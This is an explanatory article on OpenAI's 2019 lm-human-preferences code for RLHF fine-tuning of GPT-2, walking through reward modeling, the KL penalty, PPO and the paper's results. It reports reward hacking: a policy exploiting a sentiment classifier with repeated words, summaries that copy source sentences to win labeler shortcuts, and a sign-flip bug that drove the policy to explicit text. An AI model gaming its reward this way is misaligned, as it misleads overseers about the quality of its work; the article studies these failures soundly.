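# lm-human-preferences: OpenAI's 2019 code for fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences

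## What OpenAI released in 2019

OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences* is a code repository for fine-tuning a language model on human judgments of its writing. OpenAI published it on GitHub in September 2019 to accompany *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe training OpenAI's GPT-2 model to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize texts. People chose between samples of text, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and the researchers then trained GPT-2 to score well on that network. Researchers now call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it later became a standard step in building chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Costa Huang and two co-authors call the repository OpenAI's original RLHF codebase in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023).

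### GPT-2, rewards and the KL penalty

GPT-2 is a neural network that OpenAI trained on a large body of web text to predict the next token. A token is a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. Given any text, the model assigns each token a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

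In one story excerpt from the paper, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The excerpt is the query, and the model's continuation is the response. In one response from GPT-2 before any preference training, a character asks to speak to the police officer, which is plausible and neither happy nor sad.

Sampling temperature controls how strongly the random pick favors likely tokens. The code divides the model's raw scores by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities. Suppose "smiled" is twice as likely as "frowned" to follow "The constable" at T = 1. It becomes about 2.7 times as likely at T = 0.7 and four times as likely at T = 0.5. Lower temperatures therefore give more predictable text. Ziegler and colleagues used a temperature below 1 in all their experiments to improve sample quality.

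Ordinary supervised fine-tuning would train GPT-2 to reproduce an example of a happy ending to the police station scene. Reinforcement learning doesn't need an example ending. Instead, the model writes a response, receives a number called the reward, and is updated so that responses with high rewards become more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, written π. An episode is one query and one sampled response.

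The reward has to come from people, because no formula measures how happy a scene in a police station is. But the paper's training runs used two million episodes each, far too many for people to score every response. A second network, the reward model, scores them instead. It takes a query and a response and gives the pair one score, and it learns from a much smaller set of human choices. If people tend to pick the continuations in which the constable is friendly, the reward model comes to score friendly constables highly. After training based on 5,000 human choices, the policy produced a response to the excerpt in which the constable stood up and smiled, pleased to see the visitors.

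Training for the score alone ruins the text. In a trial that rewarded positive sentiment with nothing to hold the policy back, GPT-2 followed a passage about love with strings of words like "easily easily easily". The code therefore keeps a reference model, written ρ, which is a frozen copy of the language model from which the policy started. Say the policy gives the sentence about the smiling constable 20 times the probability that the reference model gives it. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so on that response the two models differ by 3 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over responses y that the policy itself writes to queries x:

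KL(π, ρ) = average of log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ], with y sampled from π

Training multiplies the log ratio by a coefficient β and subtracts the result from the reward. A happier response therefore increases the total reward only if its gain in score exceeds this KL penalty for departing from ordinary GPT-2 prose. The penalty also helps define the story tasks. People judge only style in these tasks, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

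### Why the authors wanted to learn rewards for language

Researchers had trained systems to learn a reward from comparisons before 2019. In 2017, Paul Christiano, who later coauthored *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with colleagues on agents that learned from people's choices between short clips of behavior. Those agents acted in simulated environments. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the new work, says that Atari games and robotics tasks do not capture the complexity of language.

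Some researchers had already used human judgments of text in reinforcement learning, including Kreutzer and colleagues for translation in 2018 and Jaques and colleagues for dialogue in 2019. The idea of using a KL term to keep a policy close to a pretrained model comes from Jaques and colleagues. Böhm and colleagues were learning a reward for summaries from human evaluations at the same time as OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues mostly added scale and generality. They used a large pretrained language model as both policy and reward model, on several tasks, without task-specific components.

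They give a practical reason and a safety reason for wanting this. The practical reason is that the alternatives have limits. They argue that supervised training is not enough to correct the mistakes a model makes when it generates its own text. Automatic rewards allow reinforcement learning, but the usual ones, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count overlaps in wording with a reference text, and training hard against such a count can make the writing worse. They find dialogue the most pressing case, because it is difficult even to define the goal of a conversation without the human who takes part in it.

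The safety reason concerns methods that OpenAI's researchers and others had proposed for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to AI assistants. In recursive reward modeling, systems trained on earlier rewards help people evaluate the next systems. All three methods require people and machines to exchange complicated ideas, which in practice means using natural language. OpenAI adds that a reward learned from language could represent a rule like "don't lie" during training.

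This argument is about where the research was heading, and training GPT-2 to write happy stories does not test it. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" says that language models of the time were unlikely to be ready for debate or amplification in full generality, and presents its work as a step toward them.

### The four tasks

In two of the tasks, GPT-2 continues stories from BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books. In the other two, it summarizes Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") and news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Ziegler and colleagues treated every task as text completion. For a summary, the query is the post or article followed by "TL;DR:", and whatever GPT-2 writes next is its summary.

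| Task | Query | Response | Temperature | Control of KL | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | BookCorpus excerpt, 32 to 64 tokens | 24 tokens | 0.7 | β adjusted to reach 10 nats | 5,000 |
| Physical description | BookCorpus excerpt, 32 to 64 tokens | 24 tokens | 0.7 | β adjusted to reach 6 nats | 5,000 |
| TL;DR | Reddit post, up to 500 tokens | up to 75 tokens | 0.7 | β fixed at 0.03 | 60,000 |
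| CNN/Daily Mail | news article, up to 500 tokens | up to 75 tokens | 0.5 | β fixed at 0.1 | 60,000 |

A KL target of 10 nats allows a typical response from the policy to be about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. Over 24 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token, so the policy can reach the target just by consistently favoring cheerful words.

In all four tasks, a person reads a query and four responses and picks the best one, and the label records that choice. OpenAI used four responses rather than two because reading the query takes time, and a choice among four gives more information per reading. It had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but careful people used the scale differently, scores bunched around values like 7 and 8, and people's standards drifted as the policy's writing changed.

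Scale AI supplied the labelers, who worked from short written instructions and example comparisons that the authors had judged themselves. For sentiment, labelers were told to pick the most positive and happy continuation, taking into account the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. For description, they were told to consider only physical details about how the scene looks, sounds or smells. Summaries had to be useful and accurate, make sense on their own, and include no information that was not in the source. For news articles, a quotation that did not appear word for word in the article also counted against a summary.

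Rules about length kept the comparisons natural. Story excerpts began and ended at a period. A continuation had to contain a period between its 16th and 24th tokens, and the program cut it off there as a rough way to end on a full sentence. Summaries needed a line break between tokens 55 and 75. During reinforcement learning, a response without the required period or line break got a fixed score of −1, regardless of its quality.

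### What the repository contains

The code trains a reward model from a file of human labels and fine-tunes GPT-2 against a reward model. In the README, OpenAI demonstrates both steps with the physical description task. One command trains the reward model, another trains the policy, and a third runs both in turn. A separate script prints samples from a trained policy. OpenAI also provided trained models, so users could skip training the reward model, or skip training altogether and just sample. The code is under the MIT license, which permits almost any reuse.

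The human labels are probably the hardest part of the release for an outsider to replace. In the paper, OpenAI promises "some of the human labels" from the main experiments. The labels for physical description are in descriptiveness/offline_5k.json. In *Preference learning for ABC music generation*, gwern (2019) describes adapting the code that December to write folk tunes. The lines his patch deletes show OpenAI's original settings: best-of-four labels, 4,992 of them for training, with queries of 64 tokens and responses of 24. (The reward model trained on batches of 32, and 4,992 is the largest multiple of 32 below 5,000.) In *lm-human-preference-details*, Costa Huang (vwxyzjn) lists training runs on the physical description file and on its counterpart for sentiment, sentiment/offline_5k.json.

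It is less clear whether OpenAI released the summarization labels. Huang, again as vwxyzjn, keeps a copy of the released files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The copy, *lm-human-preferences*, has a folder for each of the four tasks, which suggests that OpenAI released labels for summaries too. But the only file named in the upload history for either summarization folder, tldr/valid-subset.json, looks like a set of Reddit posts, not judgments. In *About bookCorpus and tldr/train-subset.json*, shuyuthriving requested the companion file, train-subset.json, along with the book passages, and learned that the file was no longer available.

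### What OpenAI left out

The repository has no code for generating labels. OpenAI documents what it calls a simple format for questions and answers, so users can write labeling tools that produce compatible files. gwern's patch, for instance, sets the reward model to use a local file of judgments about Irish tunes.

The release also lacks online data collection. In the offline method, people label samples from the reference model once, before reinforcement learning starts. In the online method, people keep labeling fresh samples from the changing policy, and the system retrains the reward model on the new labels. OpenAI released code only for the offline method but trained its main summarization models with the online one. The launch script defines both summarization tasks, but it cannot reproduce that training. The story tasks are a closer match, since the paper's main setting for them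 used 5,000 offline labels.

The largest gap between the paper and the release is the size of the model. The paper's experiments with human labels used a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and 36 layers. The public code works with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. According to the paper, the code works only with that model, while in the README OpenAI says only that it has not tested any other. The trained models in the release are also small. In the paper, OpenAI used the 124M model in tests where an automatic sentiment score replaced human judgment, so the paper's figures for how often people preferred the tuned GPT-2 do not apply to the models that the public could download.

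The released files contain human comparisons of responses from the 774M GPT-2. A user of the repository trains a 124M reward model on these comparisons and then applies it to the writing of a smaller GPT-2. This differs slightly from the offline method in the paper, where the labeled samples come from the same model that then becomes the policy. The smaller model's writing is presumably clumsier, so it may contain kinds of error that were rare in the reward model's training examples.

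### The state of the repository

OpenAI put two status notices at the top of the README. In the first, it describes the code as an archive, provided as is, with no updates expected. In the second, it says it moved the accompanying files from Google's cloud storage to Microsoft's Azure and updated all references to the old storage address, and it warns that the code may no longer work. The README's example commands still contain the old address, so anyone who copies them has to substitute the new one.

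"Archive" is OpenAI's label. GitHub's separate archive setting, which makes a repository read-only, was still off in April 2025. At that point, the code had last changed on July 25, 2023. In the second notice, OpenAI invites outside contributors to send fixes. The instructions also call for Python 3.7.3 and TensorFlow 1.13.1, which date from the time of the release. For most users, that old software is a bigger obstacle than the change of address.

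## How the code trains a reward model and fine-tunes GPT-2

Each experiment starts in launch.py, which sets its data, batch sizes and learning rates. train_reward.py then fits a reward model to the human labels, and train_policy.py fine-tunes GPT-2 against that reward model. Both scripts use rewards.py for the reward model, policy.py for the policy, and language/model.py for the GPT-2 network inside both models. The physical description task is the easiest to follow because the deleted and unchanged lines in gwern's patch preserve most of its original settings. For the rest of the code, Huang and his co-authors' Hugging Face post traces nearly every step to its file and line.

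### From human choices to a score

The code reads each human label in the format documented in label_types.py, joins the query to each of the four responses, and runs the reward model on each joined text. In the story tasks, each joined text always has 88 positions, 64 for the query and 24 for the response.

The reward model is a copy of the reference model with one new output layer, which starts with small random weights. That layer produces a number at every position, and rewards.py keeps only the last one. GPT-2 processes text left to right, so only the last number can depend on the whole response.

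Training compares the four scores with the person's choice. It turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the chosen response b:

loss = −log [ exp(r_b) / (exp(r_0) + exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3)) ]

Suppose four continuations of the police station scene score 1.2, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1, and the person picked the first. The exponentials of these scores are 3.32, 1.35, 0.67 and 1.11, which sum to 6.45. The first continuation therefore has a probability of 0.515, and the loss is 0.66. If the person had picked the third, its probability would be only 0.10 and the loss 2.26. A network that scores all four equally has a loss of 1.39. Each update raises the chosen continuation's score relative to the other three, and raises it more when its probability was low.

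Ziegler and colleagues print this loss as equation (1) without the minus sign. Minimizing the printed version would train the reward model to give the chosen response the lowest score of the four, so the omission must be a mistake.

The script goes through the labels once, because several passes would risk overfitting such a small set. The 4,992 labels, in batches of 32, give 156 updates, during which the learning rate falls to zero. The reward model and the policy are separate networks. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to combine them, hoping that a shared network would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation by the policy. These attempts failed because the policy's episodes far outnumbered the human labels, so maintaining performance on both tasks meant repeating the labels until the reward model overfitted.

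### Giving the score a fixed scale

The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all four changes nothing, so two reward models with the same training data can end up with very different average scores. The code corrects for this with two numbers in rewards.py, a gain g and a bias b:

score = g × raw score + b

To set the gain g and bias b, train_reward.py generates responses to queries from the task with the reference model (launch.py sets the number of samples to 256) and measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their raw scores. It then sets g = 1/σ and b = −μ/σ, so that the scores of the reference model's responses have mean 0 and variance 1. If the raw scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5, so a raw score of 5 becomes 1. The script does this once before training the reward model and again afterwards.

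A score of 1 now means that a response is one standard deviation better than the reference model's average. This matters in policy training, where the penalties are fixed amounts on the same scale.

### Sampling, and the period rule

For policy training, language/datasets.py cuts the story excerpts and pads short ones to 64 positions with a token outside GPT-2's vocabulary. The network masks the padding, so it doesn't affect the predictions.

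Then policy.py samples exactly 24 tokens from the full vocabulary, continuing even if GPT-2 produces its end-of-text marker. The code applies a temperature of 0.7 both when it samples a token and when it calculates the token's log probability for training. Huang and his co-authors informally tried leaving the temperature out of the log probability calculation, and found that the KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse. Training normally runs on eight GPUs, and utils/core.py gives each process its own random seed so that their responses differ. In lm_tasks.py, however, every process shuffles the dataset with the same seed, which Huang suspects is a bug.

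To apply the period rule, train_policy.py looks for the first period from position 16 onward and replaces everything after it with padding. A response with periods at tokens 9 and 20 therefore ends at token 20, and the reward model scores the shortened text. If the only period is at token 9, the code replaces the reward model's score with a fixed −1, which is one standard deviation below the reference model's average. An ordinary finished sentence therefore gets a higher reward than a vivid one that runs past token 24.

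Only the token for a plain period counts as a sentence ending, so a question mark doesn't satisfy the rule. Ziegler and colleagues chose the rule because it was easy to build into the training loop. gwern's folk tunes didn't need sentence endings, so he removed the penalty by changing one line of the scoring function.

### Charging each token for its distance from the reference model

With the KL penalty taken off the score, the full reward for a query x and response y is

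R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of the tokens' log ratios. train_policy.py penalizes each token by its log ratio and adds the score to the last token's reward.

The Hugging Face post has a convenient example, in which "usually" is the query and ", he would" is the response. After one update, the policy has made the comma and "he" somewhat less likely than they are under the reference model, and "would" about 1.9 times as likely. With β = 0.15 and a score of 0.4, the rewards are:

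| Token | Log ratio | −β × log ratio | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −0.3315 | 0.0497 | | 0.0497 |
| he | −0.0426 | 0.0064 | | 0.0064 |
| would | 0.6351 | −0.0953 | 0.4 | 0.3047 |

They add up to 0.361, which equals 0.4 minus 0.15 times the total log ratio of 0.261. A token can get a small bonus when the policy has made it less likely, as the comma does here. These bonuses don't produce a net gain over many samples, because the average log ratio of the policy's own responses is never negative.

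The Hugging Face version of this example omits the minus sign before the KL term, so the policy would get a higher reward for drifting away from the original model. The paper's formula includes the minus sign, and OpenAI's code also subtracts the term in practice. One sample that vwxyzjn logged from the original code has a score of 1.86, a KL of 7.88 and a total of 0.68, which is 1.86 − 0.15 × 7.88. The signs are worth checking because a bug that flipped two of them once ruined a training run at OpenAI.

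The formula also determines what perfect training would produce. The best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

If the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses and one scores a full point higher, the best policy at β = 0.15 produces the higher-scoring one about 790 times as often. Doubling β to 0.3 cuts that ratio to about 28. But a response that the reference model would almost never produce stays rare unless its score is enormous, which keeps the text readable.

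In the trial without the penalty, the reward came from a sentiment classifier that Ziegler and colleagues had trained on Amazon reviews. The policy continued the excerpt about love and the two others they printed, about someone's clothes and an exploded aircraft, with the same "easily easily easily" line. The classifier gave such text a score of about +8, equivalent to 99.97% certainty that it was positive. Its training on real reviews had not prepared it for strings like these.

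The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choice of tokens varied. The text became more varied but was still gibberish, with phrases like "Love this ride instantly tightly". Rewarding randomness is therefore not enough, and training must also keep the policy close to ordinary language.

### From rewards to an update

A batch in the public code has 512 responses of 24 tokens each, and every token now has a reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses these rewards to make some tokens more likely and others less likely, while limiting how much one batch can change the policy.

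First, train_policy.py whitens the rewards. It subtracts the batch mean, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the mean back. If the three rewards in the table were the whole batch, they would become −0.416, −0.745 and 1.522. Their sum is still 0.361, but the differences between them are much larger.

The next step estimates how much better things went after each token than predicted. The prediction comes from the value head, an extra output layer on the policy. Its weights start at zero, so at first it predicts 0 everywhere. It learns to predict the return, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines as the sum of all rewards from a given point on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor. OpenAI set the discount factor to 1, so the score at the end of a response counts in full for the first token too.

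The difference between outcome and expectation is the advantage A. The code works it out backwards from the last token:

A(t) = reward(t) + V(t+1) − V(t) + λ A(t+1)

Here V is the value head's prediction, and V and A are both 0 after the end of the response. The parameter λ controls how much credit an earlier token gets for a later surprise. In the paper, Ziegler and colleagues say only that they used default values for PPO's remaining parameters. The PPO implementation in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, largely follows theirs, and the library's *Trainer* page lists a default λ of 0.95. Several other defaults there (a discount of 1, four passes per batch, a horizon of 10,000 for the β controller) match OpenAI's code, so OpenAI very likely used 0.95 too.

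With λ = 0.95 and a value head that still predicts 0, "would" has an advantage of 1.522. The advantage of "he" is −0.745 + 0.95 × 1.522 = 0.701, and that of the comma is −0.416 + 0.95 × 0.701 = 0.250. The code then whitens the advantages too, this time setting their mean to zero, which gives 1.325 for "would", −0.234 for "he" and −1.091 for the comma. The update will make "would" more likely and the other two tokens less likely. In a real batch the code whitens across 12,288 tokens, so the update can make every token in a good response more likely at the expense of worse responses.

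PPO's limit works through the ratio q, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch. (The KL penalty, by contrast, always measures against the frozen reference model.) The policy loss for one token is

−min( q × A, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where clip holds q between 0.8 and 1.2. Raising the probability of "would" lowers the loss until q reaches 1.2, and beyond that there is nothing to gain. For the comma, the gain stops once q falls to 0.8. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, users learn to expect a ratio near 1 and to treat values like 2 or 0.1 as a sign of overly drastic updates. The clip seldom comes into play in OpenAI's code: at the start of one run that Huang logged, it affected about 0.5% of tokens.

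The value head trains at the same time, on the squared error between its prediction and the return. The code clips this loss too. If the new prediction for a token differs from the old one by more than 0.2, the code also calculates the error with the change limited to 0.2, and uses the larger of the two errors. By default, TRL multiplies the value loss by 0.1 before adding it to the policy loss.

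The code makes four passes over each batch, with one update per pass, then discards the batch and samples new responses. In the first pass every ratio is 1, so the clip can only take effect from the second pass on. The learning rate declines to zero over the run, as it does for the reward model.

### Adjusting β during training

A fixed β does not guarantee a fixed distance from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For the story tasks they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller in train_policy.py adjust β after every batch:

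error = KL / target − 1, held between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + error × n / 10,000)

Here n is the number of episodes in the batch, and 10,000 is the horizon. Suppose the target is 6 nats and a batch of 512 episodes has a KL of 9. The KL is 50% above the target, but the clip reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.2. The multiplier is 1 + 0.2 × 512 / 10,000 = 1.01024, so β rises from 0.15 to about 0.1515. No batch of this size can change β by more than about 1%, so doubling it takes at least 68 batches, or roughly 35,000 episodes.

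The paper's controller uses a constant of 0.1 where the code uses n / 10,000. The two values are almost equal at the paper's batch size of 1,024. The public code uses smaller batches, so each batch changes β half as much, but β changes at the same rate per episode.

β can change substantially over a full run. vwxyzjn's logs from the PyTorch reproduction include the score, KL and total reward of individual samples, which are enough to calculate β. It started at 0.15 in both a sentiment run and a description run, and rose to about 0.165 in the first and 0.37 in the second. By that point, the penalty per nat of KL in the description run was about two and a half times its initial value.

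### The paper's settings and the public ones

Someone who runs launch.py unchanged does not repeat the paper's experiment. For the description task, the settings compare as follows:

| Setting | Paper | Public launch.py |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 774M GPT-2, further trained on BookCorpus | 124M GPT-2 |
| Human labels | 5,000 | 4,992 |
| Reward model batch size | 8 | 32 |
| Reward model learning rate | 0.0000177 | 0.00005 |
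| Policy training episodes | 2 million | 1 million |
| Policy batch size | 1,024 | 512 |
| Policy learning rate | 0.0000141 | 0.00001 |
| KL target | 6 nats | 6 nats |

(gwern's comment beside his new policy learning rate gives the original as 0.00005, but the line he deleted has 0.00001.)

The public code uses half as many episodes as the paper and half the batch size, so both runs have about 1,950 batches. With four passes per batch, the policy gets about 7,800 updates in each run. Each update in the public run uses half as many responses, so it is noisier. The reward model's training differs more. It gets 156 updates in the public code and 625 in the paper, and the public code's learning rate is nearly three times as high.

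The starting model also matters, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to it. Ziegler and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on BookCorpus with ordinary supervised learning, so their reference model already wrote in the style of fiction before any training on human judgments. The public configuration names only the 124M model, which vwxyzjn matched with the standard pretrained GPT-2, so there the penalty pulls the policy toward general web prose instead. The KL target for the sentiment task is also lower, at 6 nats in the settings that Huang and colleagues list compared with 10 in the paper.

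## What the 2019 experiments and a later outside trial found

### A test with a known reward

Ziegler and colleagues began with a task where they knew the true reward, so they could measure how well the method worked. Instead of asking a person to choose a continuation, the program picked the one that their sentiment classifier scored as most positive. The classifier was a six-layer network trained on Amazon reviews. The policy was the 124M GPT-2 with a KL target of 8 nats, and they repeated the runs with five random seeds.

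For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-2 directly on the classifier's score. Policies trained on a reward model did nearly as well once the reward model had learned from 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's choices. Early in training, the reward model sometimes sped up progress.

Because the reward was known, the researchers could also estimate the best possible result at a given KL. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by exp(score / β), following the formula for the optimal policy. After two million episodes, the length of the main experiments, the trained policies were still well short of this optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate works only at fairly low KL, because the continuations that matter at high KL almost never appear in the reference model's samples.

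### Story continuations

For the style tasks, real people replaced the classifier and the 774M model replaced the small one. Each comparison between two models used 1,024 story excerpts, and the majority of three labelers decided the winner for each excerpt. The model trained on 5,000 offline labels won this often:

| Opponent | Sentiment | Description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before preference training | 88% | 86% |
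| GPT-2 trained on the review classifier | 77% | |
| Model with 20,000 offline labels | 48% | 47% |
| Model with 5,000 online labels | 50% | 48% |

Neither four times as many labels nor online collection made a clear difference. For sentiment, 2,500 labels were enough. The description model trained with 2,500 labels did poorly, which "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" attributes to randomness in reinforcement learning.

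Training worked with 5,000 labels from people but needed at least 20,000 from the simulated judge. The human-label runs had an easier goal, since they had to beat ordinary GPT-2 rather than match a policy trained directly on the true reward. The larger model also probably learned more from each label. The paper also cites earlier evidence that pretrained language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples.

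The 77% result is the best evidence that human labels were worth collecting. The classifier had learned what positive product reviews look like, and some of its policy's continuations read like reviews. In one excerpt, a character named Ailia stands up in front of a man named Gunnar. The classifier's policy continued with "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." In a continuation from the policy trained on human choices, Gunnar smiles at Ailia and waits for her to smile back.

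Descriptive continuations improved in a similar way, but they weren't always more coherent. After an excerpt in which Ailia checks that nobody is following her, the original GPT-2 wrote that there were no signs of anyone. The tuned model wrote, "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight." This is more vivid, but the excerpt has no character named Kaya.

### Summaries that copy

Summarization took 60,000 labels, most of them collected online. The researchers compared the resulting model with several others. The supervised model learned to imitate the reference summaries, which are the human-written summaries in each dataset. A combined model started from the supervised one and then went through reinforcement learning. Lead-3 simply copies the first three sentences of the source. The 60,000-label model won this often:

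| Opponent | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Combined model | 80% | 74% |
| Human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Model with 60,000 offline labels | 64% | 65% |
| Model with 30,000 online labels | 40% | 62% |
| Model with 15,000 online labels | 79% | 47% |

The model beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to a rule for copying three sentences, which is a suspicious combination. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" calls the first result worrisome. Ranking the models by ROUGE, which counts overlaps in wording, also gave a different order. On news articles, the 60,000-label model averaged 28.7, below the supervised model's 31.1 and the combined model's 31.6.

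The reason is that the model had learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail, compared with 6% and 30% for the combined model. For an article about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, the 60,000-label model produced two sentences from the article, one about the bad weather and one about how an overnight stop had stretched to two and a half weeks.

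The model copied selectively. On TL;DR, 28.3% of its summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". On news articles, the rate fell from 77.6% to 1.4% when a colon in the first three words suggested a headline-like opening. But GPT-2 also tended to skip such openings before fine-tuning, so the authors could not tell whether the reward model had learned to do more than reward copying.

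Copying made the summaries accurate. The authors checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model, counting a summary as accurate only if the source supported every statement in it:

| Model | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Combined | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| 60,000 labels | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The supervised and combined models paraphrased more, and often got it wrong by swapping names or merging sentences that didn't belong together.

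Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced the copying.

This doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to the reference summaries, which OpenAI considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The second explanation is that labelers used a shortcut, which OpenAI describes as "if the summary copies, then select it." Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is true.

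The shortcut explanation is stronger for Reddit posts than for news. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) found that labelers under much closer supervision still preferred lead-3 to the news references, and the researchers generally agreed with the labelers. On Reddit posts, simple copying did poorly. But some Reddit references are easy to beat. For example, the reference summary of one long post about the singer Emma Blackery is "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

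### How far the judges agreed

To measure agreement, the authors took 100 queries per task that five labelers had each answered, and two authors answered them too. They did this for sentiment and TL;DR. The figures are the chance that two people picked the same response out of four:

| Pair | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| An author and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
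| Two authors | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

(The paper's main text mistakenly gives the figures for two labelers as the agreement between authors and labelers.)

On TL;DR, labelers agreed with one another more often than with the authors. This is only weak evidence that many labelers used the same shortcut, because the difference is small relative to the margins of error. All the responses in this check came from the reference model, so the check doesn't measure agreement on the heavily copied summaries that appeared later in training.

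Part of the disagreement came from the task itself. If one summary is accurate but misses the main point and another covers everything with a small error, people can reasonably disagree about which is better. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggests asking labelers to describe a problem with a summary or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that both are flaws.

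A more basic limitation of the win rates is that Scale's labelers both supplied the training data and judged the finished models, which Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous". A high win rate shows that the policy learned what these labelers choose, including their shortcuts, but not that its writing is better by any other standard. nostalgebraist, in *on learning to summarize*, makes the same objection to OpenAI's 2020 follow-up and compares the setup to evaluating a model on its training data. In 2019 Ziegler's team often judged samples themselves, but they were uneasy about publishing their own ratings and included only those from the accuracy check.

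Training runs with human labels were also expensive, so OpenAI repeated few of them. It omitted error bars from the style results because it couldn't estimate how much results varied between runs. The summarization results suggest the variation was large. The 60,000-label model lost to the 30,000-label one on TL;DR and to the 15,000-label one on news, even though more labels should not make a model worse. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a win rate of 88% or 96%.

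### Online collection and batches

In the online runs, the system set a schedule for how many labels it needed before each training episode n:

labels needed = N₀ + (N − N₀) × [ 1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)² ]

N₀ is the number of labels collected before training, and N is the final total. The schedule required most labels early, with three quarters of those beyond N₀ due by halfway through training, and the system paused if they had not arrived. It retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, each time starting again from the reference model and using all the labels collected so far.

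The online TL;DR model beat the offline one 64% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 71%, which doesn't match its table of results.) On news articles, online collection also raised the average ROUGE score by about three points, but according to the paper, this gain could be mostly noise. The evidence favors online collection for summarization, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Online collection caused serious problems. A bug in labeling, reward modeling or policy training could break the whole run, and the researchers found the parts hard to debug separately. Labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes, which left little time to check them. By the time Scale identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. Scale tested freelance labelers by mixing in questions with known answers, but those questions used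 the reference model's writing. As the policy's writing changed, a labeler could in principle tell the test questions from the real ones.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches would be better. Researchers would label samples from the current policy, train a reward model, freeze it while they trained the policy, and then repeat with samples from the new policy. The reward model would still be trained on the policy's new writing, and people would have time to check the labels. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach the following year.

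### The run with flipped signs

During one training run, the policy learned to answer every excerpt, however innocent, with sexually explicit text. A bug introduced by a code change had flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty.

The text stayed fluent because of the way the two errors combined. Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, gives a plausible reconstruction, in which the error affected both the penalty and the total reward that contains it:

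| Version | Quantity the policy maximizes |
|---|---|
| Intended | score − β × KL |
| Total flipped | −score + β × KL |
| Total and penalty both flipped | −score − β × KL |

If only the total were flipped, the policy would be rewarded for moving away from ordinary language and would produce gibberish. With both flipped, the penalty works normally and only the score is reversed, so the policy learns to write the lowest-scoring text it can in good English. Labelers had to reject explicit content, so that is what the policy produced. OpenAI never published the faulty code, so the exact mistake is unknown.

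The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They proposed a safeguard modeled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop the line. With it, the labelers reading the samples could have stopped the training.

The forum post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* cites the incident as a real example of an error that could make a powerful AI pursue the opposite of human values. The incident shows that such a reversal can leave a system working competently, but it is weak evidence of how likely a reversal would be in a system with more checks.

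### gwern's folk tunes

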